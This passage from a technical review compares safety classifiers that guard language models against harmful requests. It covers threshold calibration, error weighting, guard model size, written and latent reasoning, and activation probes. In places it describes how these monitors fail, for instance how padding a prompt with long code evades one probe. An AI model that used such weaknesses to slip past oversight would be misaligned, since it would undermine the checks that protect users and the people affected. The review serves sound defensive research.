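Despite these flaws, Tehabsim and colleagues provide good evidence for calibrating on real conversations. They first set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on Dolly, a set of human-written instructions for training models. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts, depending on the guarded model. Thresholds carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat. On Llama 2, calibrating on ToxicChat instead of Dolly cut MTK's false positive rate from 23.6% to 5.4%, but its detection rate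 also fell from 96.5% to 57%, because much of the higher rate had come from flagging too many prompts.

Even real conversations from one service predict refusal rates on another imperfectly. The systems in the *Constitutional Classifiers++* paper refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of production traffic, which was less than they refused on WildChat. Classifiers with the same refusal rate on WildChat also had different rates in production.

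### Weighting the errors

The weights of 50, 5 and 2 that Kramár and colleagues used to set thresholds at Google DeepMind also give them a single number for comparing classifiers. Their published results match this formula:

$$E = \frac{50\,\bar a + 5\,\bar m + 2\,\bar h}{57}$$

Here *ā* is the average false positive rate on ordinary traffic, *m̄* the average miss rate over five sets of attacks, and *h̄* the average false positive rate on hard benign cases, which are harmless requests about security. (The formula printed in the paper weights every test set separately, which would give Gemini 2.5 Flash an error of 3.1% instead of the published 2.04%.)

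The weights decide which of Google's two larger models wins. Flash misses fewer attacks, while Pro raises fewer false alarms:

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|
| False alarms, ordinary traffic | 0.50% | 0.23% |
| Misses | 11.5% | 19.0% |
| False alarms, hard benign cases | 16.9% | 9.9% |
| Weighted error, misses weighted 5 | 2.04% | 2.21% |
| Weighted error, misses weighted 1 | 1.32% | 0.94% |

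Both rows of weighted errors come from the same decisions by the same models. The model with the lowest weighted error changes at a miss weight of about 3.7. Kramár and colleagues originally used a weight of 1, changed it to 5 when they saw very high miss rates, and put the results for the original weight in an appendix. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but they settled on the weights after seeing some results.

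At the example's base rate of one harmful request in 100,000, weights of 50 on the false positive rate and 5 on the miss rate treat one miss as equivalent to about 10,000 false alarms on ordinary traffic. This is because the weights apply to rates, and harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones. A rise of one percentage point in the false positive rate means 100,000 more false alarms a day, while the same rise in the miss rate means one more missed attack. With a miss weight of 1, one miss would be equivalent to about 2,000 false alarms. If harmful requests were a hundred times more common, both figures would be about a hundred times smaller, so judging whether the weights are sensible requires an estimate of the base rate.

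The two kinds of error also hurt different people. False alarms hurt users and, through complaints and lost customers, the developer. *TWGuard* (2026), which describes a guard model adapted to a local language context, reports from field experience that false positives can substantially degrade the user's experience and increase maintenance costs. A missed cyberattack request mostly hurts the victims of the attack, who may never have used the service and have no say in the weights. A developer that considered only its own losses would probably set the miss weight too low. The weight of 2 has a similar problem, since most false alarms on hard benign cases affect security professionals and students. Flash wrongly flagged about one in six of those requests, and the metric weights that rate one twenty-fifth as heavily as the rate for ordinary traffic.

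Large weights can also magnify differences measured on small samples. One of the two sets of ordinary traffic has 812 very long test prompts, of which Flash wrongly flagged six and Pro two. With misses weighted at 1, that difference of four prompts accounts for about 60% of Pro's lead.

A low average error can also hide a near-total failure on one kind of attack. With that same weighting, a standard attention probe (a probe that learns which tokens to weight most heavily) had an error of 0.94%, the same as Pro's, but missed 92% of the attacks in long prompts. An attacker who discovered this could evade the probe just by pasting in enough code. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting recall separately for each family of attacks, at a stated false positive rate, which would have made this failure obvious.

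## What larger size and written reasoning add to a classifier's accuracy

Premise 3 of the argument from speed is that smaller classifiers make more errors. To save time, a developer can shrink the guard model, or keep it the same size but stop it from writing out an analysis. These two changes reduce accuracy by different amounts.

### Five sizes trained on the same data

In the best-controlled test of size, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic turned five models from the Claude 3 Sonnet family into prompt classifiers. The four smaller models need about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much computation as the largest. The researchers trained all five on the same set of about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about making biological weapons and half harmless. Some prompts were disguised, for example with a cipher, another language or a jailbreak template.

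The test was harder than the training data. About 4,000 of its harmful prompts were dangerous biology questions disguised in various ways, some of which were absent from the training data. Another 2,500 came from red-teamers who had got a harmful answer from a guarded model in an earlier exercise. The harmless prompts included borderline ones from the OR-Bench collection. The score was the log-space area under the curve.

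Accuracy rose with size, so Premise 3 holds in this test. The model that used a quarter of the largest model's computation came fairly close to it in accuracy, but the much smaller models did far worse.

When Cunningham, Peng and colleagues retrained only the last layer of the largest model, it fitted the training data about as poorly as a much smaller model but performed about as well on the test as the 25% model. They think the knowledge already in a large model helps it classify unfamiliar examples, which may explain why size helped. A developer who checked classifiers only on data like the training set would miss most of the benefit of size.

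The sweep may somewhat understate how well small models can perform. Anthropic trained each model on an amount of text proportional to its size, and the post suggests that much longer training could shift the comparison in their favor. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger or slower one, could do the same. The sweep also covers only one topic, and nobody attacked these classifiers directly.

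### Three sizes of Gemini

Model size was a weaker predictor of accuracy in Google DeepMind's tests on cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues gave the same instructions to three Gemini 2.5 models. Flash-Lite, the smallest, had the highest weighted error, as premise 3 predicts, but Pro, the largest, did slightly worse than the mid-sized Flash.

Flash-Lite missed 55% of attacks buried in very long prompts, while Flash missed 6%. This test set accounts for about half of Flash-Lite's deficit against Flash. On short attacks, Flash-Lite missed 11%, compared with 16% for Pro.

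Pro had fewer false alarms but more misses than Flash on all nine test sets. Two equally good classifiers would show the same pattern if one had a higher threshold, so this doesn't show that Flash is the better detector. These models gave only a verdict, with no threshold to adjust, and eight alternative prompts brought no significant improvement. The paper also warns of wide error bars. The safer conclusion is that asking a larger model the same question doesn't guarantee a lower error, even though Pro also generated reasoning before it answered, often well over the minimum of 128 tokens.

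### Size on public test sets

Qwen3Guard is a family of guard models from Alibaba's Qwen team. It has a middle label, "controversial", which testers can count as unsafe (strict) or safe (loose). *RealGuard* compares three sizes on public test sets for three tasks: spotting harmful requests, refusals and harmful answers.

| Qwen3Guard size | Mean F1, strict | Mean F1, loose | Latency |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
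| 0.6 billion | 81.2 | 83.0 | 33 ms |
| 4 billion | 82.9 | 84.5 | 54 ms |
| 8 billion | 82.8 | 84.5 | 64 ms |

Going from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters added about 1.6 points, and doubling the size again added nothing.

How the "controversial" label is treated affects scores more than model size does. On harmful requests alone, the largest model scores 76.5 under the strict reading and 83.7 under the loose one, so the smallest model under the loose reading (80.7) beats the largest under the strict one. The test sets also use different thresholds for harm. Under the strict reading, the largest model scores 91.6 on Nvidia's Aegis set and 68.4 on OpenAI's moderation set. Under the loose reading, it scores 76.2 and 81.2. No single cut-off suits both sets, and adding parameters won't change that. The plateau between 4 and 8 billion parameters may therefore reflect the test sets more than the classifiers.

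Training can also matter more than size. Sai and colleagues report a mean F1 of 83.1 across five sets of prompts for GuardReasoner-1B, a guard model with 1 billion parameters. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, scores 74.2, or 80.6 if it reasons in writing first. QwQ-preview, a general-purpose reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, scores 65.9. When Sai and colleagues trained their own 8-billion-parameter guard on 127,000 examples instead of 8,000, F1 rose by 1.7 points on prompts and 2.2 on answers. Moving from 3 to 8 billion parameters raised the combined score by only 0.4 points.

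In their tables, Google's ShieldGemma has an F1 score of 9.9 with 2 billion parameters and 70.0 with 9 billion. This gap may overstate the effect of size, because an F1 near 10 usually means that a classifier flags almost nothing, and a lower threshold for the smaller model might have closed much of the gap.

Much smaller guards do surprisingly well on familiar data. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) list results for LEG, a family of lightweight text encoders, and for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model they trained to classify prompts without reasoning. Each classifier learned from one of the same three datasets. On test items from that dataset, the Llama model scored on average 0.2 points below the larger LEG encoder. On the other two datasets it scored 2.4 points higher on average, although individual results ranged from 4 points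 behind to 10 ahead. This fits Anthropic's finding that a large model's advantage appears mostly on unfamiliar inputs.

The same tables show F1 scores between 8 and 41 for Llama Prompt Guard 2, which comes in versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters. Those scores are weak evidence that small encoders are inaccurate, because Meta built Prompt Guard to catch jailbreaks and injected instructions, while the test sets measure detection of harmful content in general.

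Size is thus a reasonable predictor of accuracy within one model family trained in one way, especially for inputs unlike the training data, but it predicts very little across families. A developer choosing between two guards learns more from their training data and from where each guard separates safe from unsafe content than from their parameter counts.

### Writing out an analysis before the verdict

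GuardReasoner, which Liu and colleagues published in 2025, takes a request and a model's answer and writes a step-by-step analysis before labelling whether the request is harmful, whether the model refused and whether the answer is harmful. The analysis becomes part of the input for the labels, and GuardReasoner can use a detail from one step in a later one. Its training set has about 127,500 examples with 460,000 reasoning steps, which GPT-4o wrote. In this form of distillation, the small model imitates the larger model's analysis as well as its labels.

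Every written token needs its own forward pass, so a guard that writes *n* tokens has a running time of roughly

$$T \approx T_0 + n\,t$$

where *T*<sub>0</sub> covers reading the input and *t* is the time for one pass. Sai and colleagues timed two guards with 8 billion parameters on an Nvidia H100. Llama Guard 3, which only gives a verdict, wrote 3.7 tokens in 111 milliseconds. GuardReasoner wrote 289 tokens in 4,408 milliseconds. Fitting the formula to these two results gives about 15 milliseconds per token and 55 for the rest, so nearly all of GuardReasoner's four seconds went on writing.

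GuardReasoner scored 83.8 on the combined test sets and Llama Guard 3 scored 75.6. The gap of about 8 points overstates the value of reasoning, since the guards also differ in training data and definitions of harm.

*RealGuard* offers a fairer comparison, between copies of GuardReasoner that were trained further, some to write an analysis before the verdict and others to give only the verdict. Writing the analysis raised F1 by 0.5 points at 1 billion parameters, lowered it by 0.2 at 3 billion and raised it by 0.7 at 8 billion. The verdict-only copies started from a model that had already learned from written analyses, so these figures measure only what writing one adds when the model classifies an input. The verdict-only copy with 8 billion parameters took 68 milliseconds per input, while the original GuardReasoner took 792, more than eleven times as long, and few services would accept that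 delay for 0.7 points.

Written reasoning can even lower accuracy. In one experiment, Islam and colleagues trained the same Llama model with and without a simple written analysis, then tested each version on three datasets. The version that reasoned scored lower in all nine combinations of training and test data. When the training and test data came from the same dataset, the largest gap was an F1 of 53 with reasoning and 81 without it.

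They blame the usual training method, which averages the error over every token the model should produce. In a 300-token answer, a one-token safety label gets only 1/300 of the weight, so the model mostly learns to imitate the prose. They instead average the error separately over the reasoning, the label and the other parts, then add the averages using chosen weights. They also changed what the model writes, so that their guard, ARBITER, argues for the most plausible harmless reading of a prompt, then for the most plausible harmful one, and finally decides between them.

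With both changes, reasoning beat no reasoning in eight of the nine combinations, and by 1.5 points on average across all nine. However, the comparison didn't include a non-reasoning model trained with the new method. The new method might have helped that model too, because the safety label is only a small part of its output, which also includes formatting and quoted evidence. ARBITER is also slow, taking 9.8 seconds per prompt on an H100 when it handles prompts one at a time.

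Written reasoning, like size, seems to help more on unfamiliar data. ARBITER's paper includes results for guards that Nvidia trained on analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. Compared with guards trained on the same dataset without reasoning, Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter guards scored 0.7 to 1.1 points lower on that dataset but 1.3 to 1.9 points higher on one that was new to both. Such a large teacher may not have been necessary, since ARBITER learned from analyses written by its own 8-billion-parameter base model and beat the guards trained on DeepSeek-R1's analyses in three of four comparisons.

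### Moving the analysis into hidden states

If the analysis helps but the writing is slow, a guard could do the analysis without writing it. Sai and colleagues trained a guard called CoLaGuard to do this in stages:

1. They train a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to write an analysis and then give its labels, as GuardReasoner does.
2. They delete the first step of each written analysis and put a "latent" position in its place. Here the model doesn't choose a word. It feeds the hidden state from its last layer back in as its next input.
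3. They train the model on the remaining text and the labels. Nothing specifies what the hidden state should contain, but training adjusts it because the later predictions depend on it.
4. They repeat this until six latent positions have replaced six written steps, then delete any text that is left.

A hidden state can carry more information than a single word, but a language model expects word embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens, as its input. CoLaGuard therefore blends the two:

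$$x_t = \alpha\,h_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\sum_v p(v \mid h_{t-1})\,e(v)$$

Here *h*<sub>*t*−1</sub> is the previous hidden state and *e*(*v*) is the embedding of word *v*. The sum is the average embedding of the most likely next words, weighted by the probabilities *p* that the model gives them. The share α falls from 1 to 0.6 early in this training. Without the blend, the combined F1 was 81.8 instead of 83.8.

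CoLaGuard took 342 milliseconds, 12.9 times faster than GuardReasoner, with nearly the same F1. It is faster because it uses so few latent steps; each one takes no less time than a written token, since both need a full pass through the model. With six latent steps and about 13 tokens of output, the formula above gives 55 + 19 × 15 = 340 milliseconds, very close to the measured time.

The contribution of the latent steps is less clear. When Sai and colleagues removed all six from the trained model, F1 fell by 2.9 points to 80.9, which was still 5.4 points above Llama Guard 3. About two thirds of CoLaGuard's advantage over that guard therefore doesn't depend on the steps. The 2.9 points may also overstate their contribution, because the model was trained to use them, and one trained without them might have scored above 80.9.

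After each latent step, the guard in *RealGuard* estimates the probability that its analysis is complete. It gives a verdict once this probability passes 70% or after six steps. The version with 8 billion parameters averaged 1.6 steps. Its F1 on harmful requests was 82.82, compared with 80.98 for GuardReasoner, and its latency was 57 milliseconds, compared with 792. Its recall on those requests was lower, at 88.3% compared with 89.6%, so the higher F1 came from fewer false alarms.

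The same paper's controlled comparison covers both size and reasoning. Every version in this table started from GuardReasoner, and the scores are mean F1 over the three tasks:

| Further training | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Verdict only | 81.5 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| Written analysis, then verdict | 82.0 | 82.8 | 83.6 |
| Latent steps, then verdict | 82.7 | 84.4 | 85.0 |

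The latent versions took no longer than the verdict-only ones. With latent steps, the 3-billion-parameter guard also beat the 8-billion-parameter guard that wrote its analysis, and its latency was about a sixteenth of the original GuardReasoner-8B's. If these results hold up elsewhere, fast guards may not have to give up the benefits of reasoning.

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) introduces LR-Guard, which removes the sequence of latent steps. LR-Guard adds 32 trainable slots to the end of the prompt: 8 for the harmless reading, 8 for the harmful reading and 16 for the decision between them. The model processes all the slots in parallel during prefill, so they need no extra passes. Training uses ARBITER as the teacher. It pushes a summary of each group of slots towards a summary of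 ARBITER's hidden states for the matching piece of text, and LR-Guard's label probabilities towards ARBITER's. When ARBITER gets an example wrong, training uses the correct label instead of ARBITER's decision.

LR-Guard had a higher F1 than its teacher in six of nine combinations of training and test data. It was 19.44 times faster with one prompt at a time and 10.86 times faster in batches of 50. It gives its first verdict after 70 milliseconds, then takes another 435 milliseconds to write a structured answer that repeats the label and quotes the suspicious phrases. A developer who needs only a decision could skip most of the structured answer.

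| Guard, 8 billion parameters | Written analysis | Compressed analysis | Speed-up | F1, written | F1, compressed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CoLaGuard | 4,408 ms | 342 ms | 12.9 | 83.8 | 83.8 |
| RealGuard | 792 ms | 57 ms | 13.9 | 84.0 | 84.9 |
| LR-Guard, one prompt at a time | 9,821 ms | 505 ms | 19.4 | 89.1 | 88.9 |

The F1 scores come from different test sets and are comparable only within a row. LR-Guard's are for WildGuardMix, a public set of ordinary and adversarial prompts. The speed-ups can't be used to rank the methods either, because a slow baseline makes any improvement look bigger. LR-Guard has the largest speed-up and the longest running time, though it also generates more text. Timings for the same guard also vary. *RealGuard* measured CoLaGuard at 59 milliseconds per input in batches of eight, a sixth of the time CoLaGuard's developers reported.

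### What compression can lose

A guard can match another's average score and still do worse on disguised requests. *RealGuard* includes a test on 3,095 adversarial examples, on which GuardReasoner with 8 billion parameters scored 93.6, the RealGuard guard of the same size 92.6 and CoLaGuard 88.2. On the part of the test drawn from WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreaks, CoLaGuard scored 88.5 and GuardReasoner 96.6. RealGuard's latent steps beat the written analysis only at 3 billion parameters, by 0.1 points. In a separate test on WildJailbreak, LR-Guard caught 96.7% of the jailbreaks, slightly more than its teacher. Compression therefore doesn't always weaken a guard against disguised prompts, but a developer would have to test for this separately.

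Compression also removes the text that a human reviewer could read. RealGuard adds a second small model that generates an explanation on request in about 245 milliseconds. For the largest guard, an automated judge accepted 88% of these explanations. In one failure, a user asked whether "digoxen" was fatal and the assistant said it was not, although digoxin is a heart drug that can kill in overdose. The guard labelled the answer harmless, and the explanation described it as factual. Earlier research found that a model's written reasoning can also sound convincing without reflecting how the model reached its answer, but a reviewer at least knows that the guard had that text in its input when it chose a label.

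### Accuracy at low false positive rates

Most of these results are F1 scores on public test sets. The request test in *RealGuard* has 6,956 prompts, and the most accurate guard on it, the largest Qwen3Guard with the loose reading, classifies about 91% of them correctly. Its errors, around 600 in total, include both false positives and missed harmful requests. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, a guard could wrongly flag no more than three prompts. An improvement of one or two points in F1 is almost no guide to how many harmful requests a guard would still catch under that limit.

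Reasoning could even reduce accuracy when few false positives are allowed. When Chegini and colleagues held false positives to 1%, the guard that reasoned in writing caught far fewer unsafe items than the one that answered directly. One plausible explanation is that written reasoning pushes the guard's probabilities close to 0 or 1, leaving few intermediate scores for a threshold to separate. Latent reasoning might have the same effect, and F1 would not reveal it.

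Size may matter more in this range than the public tests suggest. Anthropic's sweep shows the clearest advantage for larger models, and it is the only one of these size comparisons to measure recall across low false positive rates. Qwen3Guard's plateau at 4 billion parameters comes from F1 scores alone. Researchers could settle the question by using each guard's probability for "unsafe" as a score, setting thresholds so that every guard refuses 0.1% of WildChat, and comparing the attacks each one catches.

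## Classifiers that read the guarded model's own activations

Premise 2 of the argument from speed is that a practical monitor must be far smaller than the guarded model. This is a fair description of a guard model, which has to process the text from scratch. An activation probe starts from vectors the guarded model has already computed, and only has to learn which patterns in them go with harmful requests. The part a developer adds can therefore be tiny and still use a large model's analysis of the text.

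A probe that reads the guarded model's activations could help when an attacker disguises a request. A request in cipher is useful to the attacker only if the guarded model can decode it. A small guard model may be unable to decode it, but the probe reads the activations of the model that decoded it. Kramár and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes defended against cipher attacks better than language models did.

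### The cost of a linear probe

The simplest probe gives the token at position *t* the score

$$s_t = \sigma(w\cdot x_t + b)$$

where *x<sub>t</sub>* holds the guarded model's activations at that token, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts *w* and *b* and leaves the guarded model unchanged. If the probe reads all *L* layers of a model whose vectors have *d* numbers each (the model's width), then *x<sub>t</sub>* has *Ld* numbers. Each number takes one multiplication and one addition, so the probe needs about 2*Ld* operations per token. A separate classifier with *N* parameters needs about 2*N*.

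For a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues take *L* = 46 and *d* = 4,096, which gives about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier the size of Gemma 3 4B would need about 8 billion operations per token, some 21,000 times as many.

These values of *L* and *d* don't seem to belong to Gemma 3, though. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 1,416 million embedding parameters for the 27B model. With one vector for each of about 262,000 tokens in the vocabulary, each vector must have about 5,400 numbers. The 46 layers match the previous generation's 27B model, but *Gemma 2* (2024) gives that model a width of 4,608. The discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion, because even with a width of 5,400 and twice as many layers, the probe would need about a million operations per token,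 one 8,000th of what the separate classifier needs.

More elaborate probes need more computation. Google DeepMind's probes read a single layer from the middle of the model, but most of them first pass each token's activations through a small neural network with two layers of 100 units. For activations of width 5,400, this takes about 1.1 million operations per token. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, attach a much larger probe to Llama-3.2-3B. It reads every token at every layer and has 35 million parameters, so it needs roughly 70 million operations per token, about 1% of what the guarded model uses. It also compares the tokens with one another, which takes additional computation that grows with the square of the prompt's length.

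### Turning token scores into one verdict

A prompt with *n* tokens produces *n* scores, and the monitor has to pool them into one. The obvious method is to average them:

$$S_{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}s_j$$

An exponential moving average instead follows the text from token to token, and the verdict depends on its highest point:

$$E_j=\alpha s_j+(1-\alpha)E_{j-1},\qquad S_{\text{EMA}}=\max_j E_j$$

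The average starts at *E*<sub>0</sub> = 0. Anthropic chose α = 0.5 in 2025 and Google DeepMind adopted the same value, so the newest token gets half the weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on. Both teams used an ordinary mean to train the probe and the moving average only when running it.

An attention probe learns a second set of weights, which give each token an importance *a<sub>j</sub>*:

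$$S_{\text{attention}}=\frac{\sum_j e^{a_j}s_j}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

Kramár and colleagues show that a probe can compute an importance-weighted average of token scores without going back over earlier tokens. It keeps a running average *A* and, when a new token arrives with score *s*, replaces it with *A* + β(*s* − *A*), where β is the new token's share of the total importance so far.

They also propose two designs that look for the most suspicious part of the text. MultiMax has several heads, each of which scores the tokens with its own weights. It takes the highest score from each head and adds them up:

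$$S_{\text{MultiMax}}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max_j s_j^{(h)}$$

The other design slides a window of 10 tokens along the text, averages the scores inside the window, and keeps the highest average:

$$S_{\text{rolling}}=\max_t\frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}e^{a_j}s_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}e^{a_j}}$$

An older version of this maximum of rolling means gives the 10 tokens equal weight. Kramár and colleagues weight them by importance, as an attention probe does. (Google's probes pool raw scores and squeeze only the result into the range from 0 to 1.)

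A toy example shows how the methods differ. Suppose harmless tokens score 0.1, each of the 10 tokens in a harmful sentence scores 0.9, and the threshold is 0.5. In methods that use attention, high-scoring tokens get 20 times the weight of the others. The last text in the table is harmless but contains two adjacent tokens that score 0.9, perhaps from the name of a virus.

| Pooling method | Harmful sentence, 15 tokens in all | Harmful sentence, 1,000 tokens in all | Harmless text, 1,000 tokens |
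|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Attention | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Exponential moving average | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Maximum (MultiMax with one head) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Rolling means, equal weights | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Rolling means, attention weights | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The mean detects the harmful sentence in the short message but misses it in the long text, where 990 harmless tokens pull the average down. A threshold of 0.105 would barely separate the two long texts, and it would also flag a harmless 15-token message that averages 0.15 because of one odd token. Attention reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a twentyfold weight on the harmful tokens doesn't offset a hundred times as many harmless ones.

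The maximum detects the sentence in a text of any length, but two odd tokens trigger it just as easily. False alarms also become more common in longer texts, since every extra token is another chance of a high score. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, independently of the others, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for a 1,000-token prompt and 63% for a million-token prompt.

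Rolling means with equal weights classify all three texts correctly, but a harmful phrase of four tokens would average 0.42 and go undetected. Attention weights would catch that phrase but also bring back the false alarm.

### Google DeepMind's comparison of designs

Kramár and colleagues compared how well these designs detect cyberattack requests sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They usually trained on about 3,200 prompts, none of them long. They trained 100 probes of each design from different random starting weights, kept the one with the lowest error on validation data, and measured its weighted error on the test sets.

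They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. AlphaEvolve started from an attention probe, tried about 2,500 designs, and arrived at a form of maximum pooling without being given one.

| Classifier | Weighted error |
|---|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 2.38% |
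| AlphaEvolve's final design | 2.53% |
| Rolling means with attention weights (the "selected probe") | 2.64% |
| Attention probe | 3.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.71% |
| MultiMax probe | 5.35% |
| Linear probe, mean | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, exponential moving average | 8.63% |

The two linear probes failed as the toy example suggests. Missed attacks account for about 83% of the mean probe's weighted error, while about 69% of the moving-average probe's weighted error comes from false alarms on very long harmless prompts. MultiMax also gives false alarms on these prompts. Doubling its heads from the default 10 to 20 raised its error from 5.35% to 38.14%, nearly all of it from such false alarms.

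The attention probe trained on long prompts had the lowest error of any probe in the table, but training on long prompts took 22 times as many resources. The selected probe's error was nearly as low without those extra resources.

Probe design mattered much more than the choice of seed. For typical seeds, the best design's error was almost four percentage points lower than the mean linear probe's. Choosing the best of 100 seeds on the validation data lowered a design's error by an average of 0.8 points and a median of only 0.3.

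Poor training may explain part of the linear probes' deficit, though. Kramár and colleagues tested their designs on public datasets about subjects such as news and ethics, using the open model Gemma 2 9B. Their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, while logistic regression, another linear classifier, had reached about 0.95 in earlier work by another team. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to training settings tuned for larger probes. If the same settings hurt the linear probe in the cyberattack test, a well-trained one would have an error below 6.18%.

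The error bars are wide. Kramár and colleagues estimated them by resampling their seeds many times and checking which design came out ahead. The selected probe always beat both linear probes, but it beat AlphaEvolve's design only 51% of the time, so the results don't show which of the best probes is better. The comparison with Gemini is even less certain because the probes' error bars reflect the choice of seeds but not the limited number of test prompts, while Gemini's reflect only the latter.

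In the paper's main results, Flash and Pro both have lower errors than every probe, although its text also says that one of the probes outperforms all the language models. With a miss weight of 1 instead of 5, the selected design does have a slightly lower error than Pro, at 0.88% compared with 0.94%. On this test, a good probe came close to a large language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

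### Suffix probes and retrained last layers

A developer can avoid pooling by getting the guarded model to gather the relevant information at a single token. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues add a suffix after the user's prompt, in which they ask whether the dialogue contains information that enables biological harm and warn that such content may be hidden in fiction or code words. The probe reads only the activations at the suffix's last token. These can reflect the whole prompt because a token's activations depend on all the tokens before it.

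The probe itself still adds almost no computation, but the guarded model has to process the suffix. Anthropic's suffix is about 95 words long, or perhaps 130 tokens. In the Azure data from Agrawal and colleagues, the median prompt and answer total 969 tokens, so the suffix would add about 13% to the computation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues assume 3%, which would be right for a conversation of about 4,300 tokens.

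A retrained last layer is a more powerful alternative to the probe and uses the same suffix. The classifier shares all but the last layer of the guarded model. It has its own copy of that layer, trained to complete the suffix with "harmful" or "not". The original layer still produces the answers that users see, so this training can't change the guarded model's behaviour. In a model with *L* layers, the copy adds about 1/*L* to the computation, in addition to what the suffix adds.

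Both methods can delay the first token of the answer because the guarded model must also process the suffix. Mean and moving-average probes do not cause this delay.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested these methods against the separate classifiers of different sizes described earlier, using log-space area as the measure. They kept the details of the largest model confidential, so the overheads here are partly illustrative:

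| Method | Assumed overhead | Accuracy compared with separate classifiers |
|---|---:|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% | Below the smallest, which has an overhead of 0.6% |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | Between those with overheads of 2% and 9% |
| Suffix probe | 3% | Between those with overheads of 2% and 9% |
| Retrained last layer | 4.25% | Close to the one with an overhead of 25% |

The moving-average probe looks like the better choice of the two stronger probes because it matched the suffix probe without needing a suffix. It did poorly in Google DeepMind's test, probably because that test included harmless prompts of around 900,000 tokens, and any method that takes a maximum is likely to raise false alarms on prompts that long.

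The retrained layer is the more serious problem for premise 2, because it roughly matched a separate model that takes about six times as much compute to run. Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers did not clearly improve results further, which suggests that the earlier layers had already extracted most of what the classifier needed.

The test included no attacks aimed at these classifiers. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that probes could do relatively worse under such attacks, partly because they are built into the model the attacker is trying to manipulate.

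### Which part of a suffix helps

In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) of the security vendor Zenity tested how much the wording of a suffix matters, using three open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They trained each probe on all but one of their datasets and tested it on the one left out.

The main suffix has 29 tokens, which would lengthen the median Azure prompt by about 3%. After the probe reads the last token, the server deletes the suffix from its stored intermediate results and continues from the user's prompt, so the user gets exactly the same answer as without the suffix.

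The table gives the average change in AUROC, in percentage points, compared with a probe that used no suffix:

| Suffix | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-12B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| States an unrelated fact | −0.14 | +1.29 | +0.07 |
| Asks the model to read carefully | −0.44 | +0.61 | +0.76 |
| Asks for a label, A or B | +3.61 | +2.71 | +1.18 |
| Asks for a label, malicious or benign | +3.82 | +3.23 | +0.59 |

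Adding a suffix that asked for a classification helped, even when the labels A and B had no stated meaning. This is probably because the request makes different kinds of attack look more alike in the model's activations. On Gemma, probes trained on some sources of harmful prompts and tested on another had an AUROC of 0.74 without a suffix and 0.93 with one. On Llama and Qwen, the AUROC was already high without a suffix.

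A classification suffix improved probe performance in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset. The gains were largest where the original probe was weak. On two datasets, the Llama probe's AUROC rose from about 0.80 to about 0.90. The Qwen probe was already close to the maximum.

David and Fomin also measured recall at a false positive rate of 1%, and naming the real categories did improve it further. A developer who relied only on the A/B result might choose the worse suffix for live traffic.

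A badly chosen suffix can also make classification worse. A suffix asking Llama to read carefully barely changed the average AUROC, but on one dataset AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

Suffixes can also be combined with pooling. David and Fomin tried them with mean, attention, MultiMax and neural-network probes, and 110 of 120 combinations beat the same probe without a suffix. The best wording depended on the kind of probe, so a developer would have to choose the suffix and probe together.

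### Probes against separate guard models

In Anthropic's 2026 tests, a linear probe almost matched a separate language model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained a probe on activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, using a loss designed for judging partial answers. They compared it with two classifiers, one built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other from a model about a third that size. They set all three thresholds to give a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat.

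The test used about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not used to train any of the classifiers. The attack success rate against the probe was about 1.4%, lower than against the smaller classifier and almost as low as against Haiku. Probes that read fewer layers did worse. Training the probe on more than about a quarter of the available data didn't improve it.

But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. Two monitors can differ in this way and still have equal refusal rates on WildChat, because few ordinary conversations involve the kind of science that the monitors are meant to detect. A chemist might therefore notice a difference that other users would not.

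The probe's scores also matched the Haiku classifier's less closely than the two separate classifiers' scores matched each other. Averaging the scores of classifiers that make different mistakes can correct some of those mistakes. Averaging the probe with the Haiku classifier worked much better than using either alone, and better than combining the two separate classifiers, even though the probe added almost no computation. A probe is therefore useful even to a developer who can run a separate guard model. Developers also use probes as the first stage of a cascade.

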